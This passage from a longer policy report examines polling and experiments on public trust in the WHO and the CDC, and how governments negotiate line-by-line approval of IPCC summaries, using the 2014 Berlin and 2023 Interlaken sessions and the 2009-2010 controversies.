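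This could explain why national polls show no simple collapse in trust in 2020. A frightened public gave the WHO some extra goodwill while Trump and other leaders were attacking it, and the balance between these effects would differ by country. It also implies that some of the goodwill would fade with the fear, even if the WHO did nothing wrong.

*Expert authority and support for COVID-19 measures in Germany and the UK* (Heinzel and Liese, 2021) tested whether an expert endorsement makes people more willing to accept a policy. In May 2020, Heinzel and Liese asked YouGov samples of 2,000 people how far they supported various measures against the virus. Some respondents read that a health ministry, a public health agency, a university or the WHO had recommended the measures, while a control group read about the measures with no endorsement. On average, the endorsements made no difference, apart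 from a possible small negative effect for universities.

That average combined two opposite reactions. When people saw the name of an institution they thought had a lot of expertise, they supported the measures more than the control group did, and when they thought it had little, they supported them less. Whether they considered the institution impartial made no consistent difference, which is surprising given how much of the argument about the WHO has been about China and its donors. The researchers randomised the endorsements but not people's existing opinions, so a low view of the WHO's expertise may reflect something else, such as hostility to lockdowns. Even so, the result suggests that an expert body's name may not win over doubters, and here it seems to have put some of them off.

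Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, tested how much politicians can damage an international organisation's standing. Their experiment involved almost 10,000 people in three countries and covered five organisations, but not the WHO. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did. In related experiments on NATO spending and refugee policy, learning where political parties stood changed Americans' views but hardly affected Germans'.

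Other evidence suggests that governments' criticism of the United Nations does little to change its public standing. Vision of Humanity describes a 2015 survey in Germany, the UK and the US that found no statistically significant effect, and a 2021 survey of ten countries that found little impact. Politicians' attacks probably matter most where people already judge institutions along party lines.

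Two American studies fit this pattern, although neither was an experiment. In *Who Trusts the WHO?*, Bayram and Shields (2021) analysed a representative survey and found that Democrats, liberals and people who favour international cooperation were more likely to trust the WHO's competence and integrity during the pandemic, while Republicans, conservatives and nationalists were less likely to. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. People who trusted the WHO's competence also tended to take more precautions against the virus, though trust in the CDC was more strongly linked to taking precautions.

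*Political Elites and Attitudes Toward International Organizations in the Trump Era* (Xu, Küssau and colleagues, 2025) used a large election survey from 2020 and found that Trump's supporters rated the WHO, the UN and NATO lower than other people did. The difference was larger among supporters who knew more about politics, possibly because they had heard more of what Trump said about these organisations. But people who already disliked international bodies may also have been drawn to Trump, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

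### The fall in trust in the CDC

The CDC is a useful comparison because researchers have repeatedly surveyed Americans about it. It made its own mistakes during COVID-19, including faulty test kits in February 2020 and a reversal on masks. Yet between 2022 and 2025, about 75 percent of Americans said they trusted its health recommendations.

Trust then dropped from 77 percent in spring 2025 to 50 percent a year later, according to *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026), which surveyed a representative sample of 2,205 adults between 19 March and 1 April 2026. In between, the second Trump administration had replaced the leaders of the federal health agencies and changed some of the agencies' vaccine advice. The school's summary, *Poll* (2026), breaks the change down by party.

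| Group | Trusted CDC recommendations, 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% | −27 |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% | −58 |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | −30 |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | +4 |

Trust fell much more after political control changed than it had during the pandemic. Partisanship alone does not explain this, because trust among independents fell 30 points. If people merely trusted whichever agency their own side ran, independents' trust should have stayed about the same, and Republican trust should have risen about as much as Democratic trust fell.

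People's stated reasons also concern the agencies' conduct. In the same poll, 68 percent thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much, and 60 percent thought the agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. Only 38 percent thought the recommendations followed the best available scientific evidence. A Democrat who trusted the CDC in 2025 but not in 2026 might be loyal to a party, or might have noticed that the agency's advice had changed without good evidence, and the poll doesn't show how many people fit each description.

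Trust in state health departments fell too, from 80 to 66 percent, and trust in local ones fell from 82 to 70 percent. Some of the distrust apparently spread to departments that the new federal leaders did not run. Distrust of official information also extends beyond health. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which majorities had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about subjects such as elections and foreign affairs. Trust had fallen since 2024.

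Because no single government appoints the WHO's leaders, it has some protection from the kind of sudden change of direction that the 2024 US election brought to the CDC. But politicians in any country can still attack it, and it has few allies there with a reason to spend political effort defending it.

### The governments that left

A government can leave the WHO even when most of its voters are content to stay. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw, citing the WHO's handling of the pandemic and how much the United States paid. In the most recent poll, taken nine months earlier, 58 percent of Americans saw a benefit in membership.

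Trump has tried twice to withdraw the United States from the WHO. He first gave notice in July 2020, but Biden cancelled it in January 2021, before the required year was over. Trump's second notice ran for the full year, and his administration announced in January 2026 that the withdrawal was complete.

The United States has left the WHO in practice, but its legal status is disputed because it gave the required notice without paying its dues. The administration treats the withdrawal as valid. The dispute affects the unpaid dues and how easily a later president could bring the country back.

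President Javier Milei's government announced in February 2025 that Argentina would also leave, and it too blamed the WHO's conduct during the pandemic. The Assembly's refusal to recognise that exit has a precedent. The Soviet Union and several of its allies announced that they were leaving in 1949, and the WHO treated them as inactive members until they returned later in the 1950s. Argentina may similarly remain a formal member that neither votes nor pays.

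Both governments gave the pandemic as a reason for leaving, and the WHO had made real mistakes, so that reason can't be dismissed as a pretext. But almost every other government saw the same mistakes and stayed. In May 2025 members agreed to pay higher fees, and a committee of the Assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The two countries that left also each had a new president who had campaigned against international institutions in general.

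Governments can stay in the WHO and still ignore its advice, as the travel bans of 2020 and 2026 showed. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) suggest that governments lose little support at home when they do this, partly because WHO advice often fails to reach voters unless an opposition party publicises it. In experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, opposition criticism of a travel ban that went against WHO advice could reduce support for the ban, but only modestly. So a government can trust the WHO's science and pay its fees, but still close the border when voters are frightened.

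### Whether people want the WHO to have more authority

None of these polls shows that people would agree to obey the WHO. A few pollsters have asked about authority directly. The most relevant question is in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), which asked American voters whether the WHO should "be given more authority to set rules for the United States to follow" in public health and pandemics, or US officials should set those rules.

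| Date | More authority for the WHO | US officials should set the rules | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 January 2025 | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| 4–5 August 2025 | 46% | 43% | 11% |

Support for giving the WHO more authority rose by 15 points in six months, far beyond each poll's margin of error of about 3 points. Nothing the WHO did in that time obviously explains the rise, but the people the question called "US officials" had changed. Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February, and some respondents may have chosen the WHO mainly because they did not want him to make the rules.

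Support also rose for following the rules of international agreements such as the Paris climate accords, from 41 to 49 percent, and for giving NATO more authority over operations involving American troops, from 18 to 25 percent. This pattern looks more like a general reaction against the administration than new enthusiasm for the WHO. The online survey also appears carelessly edited, because it prints the same past results under two questions, one about the United States and one about the UN. The WHO question does not have this problem, but it would be good for another pollster to repeat it.

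The wording made authority sound fairly painless, because it mentioned no particular rule and no consequences for a country that broke one. Another question in the August survey described a UN policy that conflicted with American law and the Constitution. Only 21 percent thought the United States should follow the UN policy, and 62 percent chose American law. The UN is not the WHO, but the difference suggests that many people who like the idea of international health rules would stop liking it if a rule overrode their own country's law.

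Even a large and stable majority would show only that people see a body as legitimate, and support that can rise by 15 points in half a year could fall just as quickly. A body that had to keep an unpopular order in force for several years would need a firmer basis than majority support.

### How much each cause explains

In the United States, party politics best explains who distrusts the WHO. In a 2024 survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by 41 points on the WHO, compared with 36 points on the UN and 30 points on NATO. People in both parties had access to the same WHO advice during the pandemic, so the advice alone cannot account for the difference. But party politics explains the decline in trust between 2021 and 2024 less well, because most of that decline came from Democrats, whose leaders were not attacking the WHO.

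Part of that decline probably reflects a wider loss of trust. Vision of Humanity compares 14 countries that Pew surveyed in both 2021 and 2024, and finds that favourable views of the UN fell in 12 of them, with the average falling from 65.2 percent to 59.7. That 5.5-point drop is close to the 7-point fall in the share of Americans who saw a benefit in WHO membership. The two questions differ, but the comparison leaves little of the decline that would need an explanation specific to the WHO.

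A general collapse in trust is less convincing over a longer period. Dellmuth and Tallberg find no steady long-term decline in how legitimate citizens consider international organisations. In the annual Edelman survey, trust in the UN rose for several years before it began to fall, and by 2024 it was back at about its 2018 level. The UN also remained more trusted than national governments. The UN's own *World Social Report* lists the pandemic among the causes of the general decline.

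The effect of the WHO's conduct is the hardest to measure, because no survey asked a representative group of people about the WHO just before and just after it changed its advice on masks, or after its scientists conceded that it should have announced airborne spread earlier. Such errors quite possibly reduced trust in it among people who paid close attention, such as doctors and aerosol scientists, without moving a national poll by more than a point or two. The errors also gave hostile politicians better arguments, so some of the apparent effect of party politics may have started with the WHO's mistakes.

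The clearest sign that the WHO's conduct can affect trust in it comes from the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which the WHO declared a pandemic and which turned out to be much milder than many people had feared. Guo and colleagues cite a Swiss study that followed public trust through the outbreak. A year after it began, trust in almost every institution had fallen, especially in the WHO and the drug companies. The WHO had further to fall because it started from a high level, but critics at the time also accused it of exaggerating the danger and of being too close to the companies that sold the vaccines.

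## How governments approve IPCC summaries

Governments must agree on every line of the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers (SPM), the part of a report that officials and journalists mostly read. Their delegates reach agreement in a meeting with the scientists who drafted the text. The WHO, by contrast, publishes its advice without asking governments to agree on the wording.

An IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years. Three Working Groups each write a volume: one on the physical science, one on the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and one on mitigation, which means reducing emissions. A Synthesis Report then combines the main findings. Each of the four reports has its own Summary for Policymakers (SPM).

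### From the outline to the final draft

Work on a volume starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Under IPCC procedures (2018), governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants. Governments then have to agree on the outline, so they influence which questions the volume addresses before writing begins. *Changing climate change* describes how several governments used the scoping of the Fifth Assessment in 2009 to ask what it would take to keep warming below particular thresholds, usually 2°C. Governments can also try to keep subjects out. De Pryck and Hulme (2022) report in *Governmental Approval* that some delegates have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines, in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

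The Bureau chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees for the Sixth Assessment, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026). Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Even so, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India supplied nearly four in ten authors for the latest volume on mitigation. Most were academics, but a few worked for companies such as Chevron and Saudi Aramco.

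The authors' text then goes through three rounds of review:

1. Experts comment on the first draft of the chapters, normally for eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts comment on the second draft, and on the first draft of the SPM, for at least eight weeks.
3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the SPM. The authors revise it again before the meeting that will approve it.

Reviewers sent almost 200,000 comments during the Sixth Assessment, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check who asked for what. Outsiders know less about the final meeting, where delegates settle many of the hardest points in side rooms.

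### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse the parts of a report in three ways, and only approval requires them to agree on every line.

| Term | What it applies to | How governments examine the text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summaries for Policymakers | Line by line |
| Adoption | The longer text of the Synthesis Report | Section by section |
| Acceptance | The full chapters of the other reports | As a whole, without discussing each line |

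When governments accept the chapters, they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. They do not negotiate the text, which often runs to more than 1,000 pages, and the cover must carry a notice that they have not approved it in detail. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content. The IPCC says the Summary for Policymakers gets closer treatment to make it as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible.

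After governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may still change them to match the approved SPM. At the session that approved the latest Synthesis Report, in March 2023, Saudi Arabia asked the authors to remove a sentence from the longer report because it no longer appeared in the SPM. Switzerland's delegate replied that the SPM must be grounded in the longer report, but that the longer report need not follow the SPM. The exchange appears in *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

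Authors can refuse any sentence that the underlying chapters do not support, because an approved SPM must be consistent with those chapters. In 2023, for instance, Iran wanted a reference to natural causes of warming, and an author objected that these causes had contributed very little. When Ecuador questioned the label "high confidence" on one finding, the IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, said that authors decide such labels. Delegates can therefore choose among supported statements, but they find it very hard to insert an unsupported one.

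The authors have no matching right to keep a supported sentence in, so delegates can drop one they cannot agree on. But the authors can threaten a scandal. De Pryck and Hulme retell an account by the philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 Synthesis Report. Governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day.

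IPCC rules also let a government record its disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, so one objector should not be able to block a text. In practice, delegates dislike being named in an SPM, and chairs prefer to keep negotiating. In 2023 Brazil objected that sentences on electric vehicles left out biofuels. Lee pleaded for approval and offered to record the objection in the minutes. Brazil said that was not enough, and the authors added a sentence on the benefits of sustainable biofuels.

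### The dispute over how fast emissions must fall

One of the longest arguments at the 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, was over paragraph B.6.1, which reports computer model results on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The draft gave the necessary emission cuts as numbers in the main text, and a footnote added that emissions would have to peak before 2025.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin records who wanted what:

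| Request | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the numbers to a footnote | Tanzania, China, India, Saudi Arabia | Luxembourg, Norway, US, UK, Finland, Australia | A table directly below the paragraph |
| Move the peak before 2025 into the main text | Denmark, Chile, Germany, Saint Lucia, US and six others | Saudi Arabia | In the main text |
| Refer in the main text to the models' assumptions | Saudi Arabia | Nobody recorded | In the main text |
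| Delete the projections for 2035 | China | Norway, US, UK, France | In the table |

The chair sent the paragraph to a "huddle", an informal meeting at the back of the room or in a corridor. After a second huddle, China itself proposed putting all the numbers and dates in a table. The authors agreed, and delegates approved a completely rewritten paragraph on the last morning.

In the final text, the pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C have emissions peaking "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025". The table gives median cuts in greenhouse gases of 43 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035, compared with 2019. China had wanted the 2035 figure deleted from a footnote, but it ended up in the body of the summary. Nine months later, at the UN climate conference in Dubai, governments including China and Saudi Arabia repeated both percentages in their joint decision. The 2025 study of British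 parliamentarians and the public found that both groups underestimate how urgently emissions need to peak.

Other disputes in Interlaken left the SPM with less information. France proposed a figure tracing the path from emissions to warming, and fifteen other countries supported it. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and India suggested adding a figure on historical and regional emissions. A huddle failed to reach agreement, and the SPM contains neither figure. Nobody had argued that France's figure was wrong, and it remains in the longer report it came from.

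Delegates weakened another message without removing it. Denmark, Norway and Germany wanted the SPM to say that electricity from solar panels and wind was "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions", but Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The delegates instead approved a sentence from the authors saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than changing to low-emission ones. That sentence is true but less informative to a finance minister.

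The session ran 49 hours over its schedule, and many delegates could not change their flights. By Sunday no African delegates were left in the room, and after Brazil's delegate left, there were none from South America either. The remaining delegates agreed informally to avoid changing the text unless they had to. When the authors proposed wording that no longer mentioned small island states, Norway and others objected that this was unacceptable after many of those states' delegates had left. A government that can afford to send only one delegate can lose its power to block a sentence if that delegate has to fly home before the session ends.

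### What approval does to the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts sent to governments with the final versions of eight summaries for policymakers from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew longer, by 17 to 53 percent. In the Fifth Assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 to 10,518 words. Four of the summaries gained figures and two lost some.

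Politically sensitive passages often grew more than the rest, but a few of them shrank or disappeared:

| Passage in the Fifth Assessment | Words in the draft | Words in the final SPM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent slowdown, or "hiatus", in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Total emissions over time and climate targets | 145 | 275 | +90% |
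| Global economic effects | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| International cooperation on mitigation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the UN climate treaty's aim of avoiding dangerous warming | 156 | 0 | −100% |

The researchers also classified the purpose of every revision to one SPM, the 2014 summary on the effects of climate change. They counted 886 revisions. The authors made 598 before the meeting, in response to written comments, and the other 288 were made at the meeting. The authors' own changes mostly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes made with delegates in the room were more often meant to make the text relevant to policy (15 percent of the purposes, compared with 6 percent before the meeting) or to cover more examples (15 percent compared with 8).

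The effect on readability was mixed. The Flesch score, which is higher for shorter words and sentences, improved in four SPMs and worsened in the other four. Most became more cohesive, with clearer links between ideas. An earlier study by Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues had found IPCC summaries harder to read than Albert Einstein's physics papers. Mach and colleagues argued that it was fairer to compare the SPMs with professionally edited summaries from the World Bank and the US government, and on several measures the SPMs were about as readable. The SPMs' main weakness was abstract, jargon-heavy vocabulary.

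These results count against the idea that governments routinely gut the summaries. But word counts don't measure how strong a passage is. Adding "in most scenarios, depending on national circumstances" to "Emissions must fall" makes the sentence longer but weaker. Gabriel Chan, an author of the 2014 mitigation volume, told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the study lacked an important test of how well the final summaries represented the full reports. The researchers were also judging work they knew as insiders. One of them, Chris Field, who called the approval process "a little jewel", had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary whose 886 revisions they classified.

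### Whose comments the authors accept

If two-thirds of the changes come before the meeting, written comments deserve as much attention as the debate at the meeting. Crippa and Bayer studied all 4,954 comments that governments submitted on the draft Summary for Policymakers of the 2022 mitigation volume to find out whether IPCC authors were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked.

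Two assistants first compared each comment with the revised draft and recorded whether the authors had changed the text to address it, and whether they had deleted anything. Every paragraph of an SPM cites the chapters behind it, so the researchers could then identify the authors responsible. One American comment, for example, asked about solar and wind power's shares of the electricity market. It concerned a figure based on two chapters with 24 authors, three of whom worked at American universities, so the share of academic authors from the commenting country was 12.5 percent.

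After leaving out the European Union's comments, purely editorial ones and those covering several points or passages, they had 3,646 comments. Authors had acted on 31 percent of them, and 8 percent had led to a deletion. The main statistical model was:

probability of acceptance = β × share of authors from the same country + country effect + passage effect

The country effect accounts for the possibility that some governments write better comments in general, perhaps because they have more staff or work in English. The passage effect accounts for some paragraphs being easier to change than others. With both effects included, the model compares how the same government fared on passages with more or fewer authors from its country.

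Each additional percentage point of academic authors from a government's own country was associated with a 0.7-point increase in the predicted chance that its comment would succeed (β = 0.007). For a paragraph about energy demand, where British academics made up 12 percent of the authors, the model implies that a British comment was 8 or 9 percentage points more likely to succeed than if there had been no British academics among them. Over the range in the data, from no compatriots to about one author in three, the predicted chance of acceptance rose from 43 to 63 percent. The predicted chance of a deletion rose from 4 to 8 percent, although this result was statistically weaker.

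Crippa and Bayer suggest that academics gain when a report features topics their government may fund. They do not think that governments pressure their scientists, because they found no clear effect for authors outside research, such as ministry officials, who should be the easiest to pressure. But the estimate for non-researchers was 0.005, close to the 0.007 for academics and much less precise, so there is little evidence that the two groups behave differently.

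A more innocent explanation is also possible. A country with many experts on energy demand will tend to supply authors for that chapter, and its government may also write better-informed comments on it. The country effect controls for a government's general competence but not for its knowledge of a particular topic. The researchers found that governments were no more likely to comment on passages their compatriots had written, and their main result held when they allowed for the length and style of comments, but neither check measures whether a comment was right.

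An experiment they ran in late 2025 did not confirm the pattern. They showed former IPCC authors six invented draft statements, each with a comment from a government, and randomly varied whether that government was the author's own. The 167 authors in the analysis were about 5 percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers estimate that detecting an effect of that size would have taken about 400 participants. They also suggested, but only after seeing the result, that real authors may be able to favour a compatriot less visibly because they decide in teams with the full report to hand.

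There is reasonable evidence that countries with many scientists on a subject get more of their comments accepted, but much less evidence about why. The advantage is not decisive, since Belgium and Saint Lucia did well with few or no authors of their own. It would still be a problem for any body that claimed to speak for all countries equally, because research capacity is unevenly spread. Bayer and Crippa (2025) argue in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* that national interests also influence governments' efforts to change the text.

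### The cuts of April 2014

The best-known dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the Fifth Assessment's summary on mitigation. The scientists' draft contained figures that showed emissions by country income group. These figures showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, which include China.

Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The 1992 UN climate treaty had divided countries into developed ones, with heavier duties, and the rest. Several developing countries feared that a grouping by income in an IPCC summary would help richer countries argue for a new division. Delegates could not agree, and three figures and ten figure panels on emissions by region or income group were cut from the SPM, according to Mach and colleagues.

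The section on international cooperation lost two-thirds of its words, including an assessment of how well the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had worked. Scientists and delegates argued through the final night without finding a compromise. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the authors, complained publicly in the following weeks. He thought part of the problem was that some delegates were also climate negotiators, who had to approve statements on the subjects they were negotiating. "That may just have been an impossible task," he told Inside Climate News. Other frustrated authors suggested that the document, which was meant to be a summary for policymakers, had become a summary written by them.

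Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the Working Group, rejected that description. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, published by PIK, the German climate institute where he worked, he said he would have liked more consensus, especially on past climate policies, but that the report and its summaries were "firmly based on the science". Defenders of the process could also point out that governments had cut material only from the summary. The chapters kept their findings on cooperation, and emissions by income group still appeared in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments do not approve line by line.

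That reply is correct. Anyone who wanted the figures could get them, and no government had made the scientists retract anything. But the IPCC writes SPMs because few ministers will read a volume of more than 1,000 pages. A false sentence in a summary may be corrected, but a reader who has seen only the summary can't tell that a figure is missing.

### Shared ownership or a partial veto

Many IPCC leaders see approval as the source of the organisation's influence. A delegate who thinks a finding is wrong can challenge the authors before publication, with the evidence in front of everyone. A government that then approves the sentence will look foolish or dishonest if it calls it unreliable at the next climate conference. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the Fourth Assessment because they had approved it. The percentages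 repeated in Dubai fit this account well.

Governments have not always stood by the summaries they approved. In October 2018 they approved the Summary for Policymakers (SPM) of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States had a statement added to the meeting record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". That December it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference. Approval made it more awkward for them to reject the findings but did not stop them from trying. Approval may matter more in court, where campaigners have begun to cite SPMs as evidence against governments.

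On the other reading, approval gives each government a partial veto over what the public reads. Zuhad Hai's *The global politics of scientific consensus* (2025) describes the IPCC as a place where states negotiate a shared understanding of the science. Hai writes that fossil-fuel-producing countries succeeded in removing references to the need to phase out fossil fuels during the approval of the Sixth Assessment. The veto is partial because IPCC authors can reject unsupported sentences, the underlying chapters are still published, and a government that objects too often will annoy the others. The veto works best for deleting statements or making clear ones vague.

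These readings describe two results of the same rule. Approval commits a government only because the government could have objected, so the IPCC would lose some of the benefit of ownership if it took away the power to object. How much the summary loses under this rule depends on the subject. Governments let the authors say more about rising temperatures, but they cut findings that sorted countries into groups or evaluated their agreements, the findings that bear most directly on who should do what.

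Some critics of the approval process would publicise the chapters and Technical Summaries more, or move the most divisive political questions to a body that governments don't control. Chan, Stavins and colleagues would keep approval but let scientists and policymakers talk more before the approval meeting. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no government approval step.

Delegates in Berlin and Interlaken argued through the night over sentences that did not bind their governments. If a finding could by itself trigger a binding AI halt, a government that opposed the halt would have far more reason to block the finding, and line-by-line approval would let it do so.

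## Whether government approval made the IPCC credible

IPCC leaders have long argued that governments take the panel's findings seriously because they approve the summaries themselves. But a body can be credible to one audience and not to another. A finance minister might find a sentence more convincing because her own delegates agreed to it, while a glaciologist might see the delegates' involvement as interference. A farmer has probably never heard of the approval process.

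### Governments and scientists

The argument that approval made the IPCC credible is most plausible when the audience is governments. In Part IV of their book on the IPCC, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) call approval "undeniably one of the main reasons" for the panel's high standing among policymakers. IPBES, which assesses research on nature, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), for its *Global Environment Outlook*, adopted a similar procedure. Drawing on twelve author meetings and more than 200 interviews, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) also conclude in *Inside the IPCC* that approval gives the text a particular kind of authority, but sometimes makes it less clear.

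Much of this evidence consists of insiders' impressions, and organisations can copy a procedure that doesn't work. The United States' actions in 2001 are a better test. In January it joined other governments in approving the IPCC's summary of the physical science. In May the new administration of George W. Bush asked the US National Academy of Sciences how certain the science was, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed from its full reports. Approval had evidently not settled these questions, even for a country whose delegates had taken part.

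A scientific body can also influence governments without line-by-line approval. The scientists who assess the ozone layer don't use it, and governments have relied on their findings for decades. Climate change is a harder case because cutting emissions threatens much larger industries, so governments may insist on more control over the text. But they may then fail to agree on one, as happened in 2025 with the summary of UNEP's latest *Global Environment Outlook*. The scientists published the report without a summary.

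Approval probably has a more limited benefit. It gives negotiators wording they can quote without reopening the scientific argument, as they did in Dubai with the emission cuts for 2030 and 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that too much government involvement can damage a body's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers.

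Government approval seems to have added little to scientists' confidence in the IPCC. In 2001, 17 national science academies called it the world's most reliable source of information on climate change, and their members could judge the chapters for themselves. In its reply to Bush, the American academy praised the full report on the physical science. It was less happy with the summary, which had less on the basis for uncertainty and more emphasis on causes for concern. The academy thought this was because scientists and policymakers had worked on the summary together. It therefore had more confidence in the full report, which governments had not negotiated.

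### The crisis of 2009 and 2010

In November 2009, weeks before a major climate conference in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails from its Climatic Research Unit. Some of the scientists involved were IPCC authors. In a 2004 email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!"

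Both papers appeared in the report anyway. In July 2010, an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, concluded that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt and that it had found nothing to undermine the IPCC's conclusions. It criticised the scientists for a lack of openness, including in how they handled requests for information.

The IPCC was more clearly at fault over the Himalayan glaciers. Its 2007 assessment put the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high", as Space Daily reported. Many of these glaciers are too thick to melt away in three decades at any plausible rate. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine's account of an interview with a glaciologist.

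On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) issued a statement about the mistake. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) quotes the IPCC admitting that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence.

The false date appeared in the chapter on Asia, part of a 938-page volume that governments accept without discussing each line. Its absence from the approved summaries is weak evidence that line-by-line scrutiny keeps errors out, because a summary omits nearly everything in the chapters. Japan's government had questioned the claim when it reviewed a draft, but the authors did not deal with the comment properly. They could have corrected the error without any government having a veto over the sentence.

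A weak claim got into a summary that governments approved line by line. The claim was that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50 percent by 2020. The authors had given it high confidence, although it rested largely on a policy paper about three North African countries. Delegates are good at spotting sentences that could hurt their country in negotiations, but they have less reason to check the source of a number that no delegation objects to.

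### The InterAcademy Council's review

On 10 March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, requested an independent review from the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies. By then, as the Council acknowledged, people were disputing the IPCC's impartiality as well as its accuracy. SCNAT's *Evaluation of the procedures to conduct IPCC assessment reports* reports that Ban and Pachauri mentioned "a very small number of errors" in their request and said the main scientific consensus had not changed.

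The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that UNEP, one of the IPCC's parent organisations, signed a $950,000 contract for the review and that several European governments also contributed. A sceptic could object to UNEP's funding, but the committee, chaired by former Princeton University president Harold Shapiro, was hardly lenient. According to Princeton University's *Assessment Report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (2010), it concluded that the assessment process had been a success overall, but that the IPCC needed better management, stronger procedures and more transparency.

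The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations over the next two years, some of them in a weaker form:

| Problem | What the review wanted | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Closer checks on how authors handle reviewers' comments and unpublished sources | Tightened its guidance and adopted a procedure for correcting errors |
| Conflicts of interest | A strict policy covering leaders and authors | Adopted one in 2011 |
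| Leadership | An executive committee that included outsiders, and a limit of one assessment for the chair | Set up a committee of insiders, and normally limited future chairs to one term |
| Uncertainty | One scale for all three Working Groups | Issued common guidance for the fifth assessment |

Pachauri, chair since 2002, stayed on. Critics had some reason to want a new leader, because the previous November he had used the phrase "voodoo science" to dismiss an Indian government paper that cast doubt on claims of rapid glacier loss.

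The review kept line-by-line approval, recommending only that governments send their comments in writing before the meeting, and did not propose that they approve the chapters too. The reviewers evidently thought that better checking by scientists, clearer rules and more open management would make the IPCC more trustworthy than extra scrutiny by delegates would.

### What surveys show about public trust

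The email affair coincided with a fall in public trust, at least in the United States. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans in late 2008 and again around the end of 2009. Between the surveys, the share who thought the world was warming fell from 71 to 57 percent. Trust in scientists as a source of information about it also fell, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. The recession and reduced news coverage of climate change may explain part of the change. The second survey ended before the IPCC admitted its mistake about the glaciers, so it cannot show how the admission affected trust.

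A more recent survey, reported by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues (2025), covered 71,922 people in 68 countries, most of whom took part in 2022 or 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. An analysis of the same survey found that people trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general. The small gap suggests that most people who trust scientists also trust climate scientists.

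These figures measure trust in a profession, and someone can trust climate scientists without knowing that the IPCC exists. Good surveys on the IPCC itself are scarce. Government approval also cannot explain differences in trust between groups who receive the same reports. In a 2016 Pew survey, 70 percent of liberal Democrats had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15 percent of conservative Republicans.

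Researchers could easily test the effect of approval directly by showing people an IPCC finding, telling half of them that 195 governments had agreed to the wording, and comparing how many in each half believed it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Until someone does, the claim that approval wins public trust is a guess, and not a very likely one, because few people know about the procedure.

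### Other explanations for the IPCC's standing

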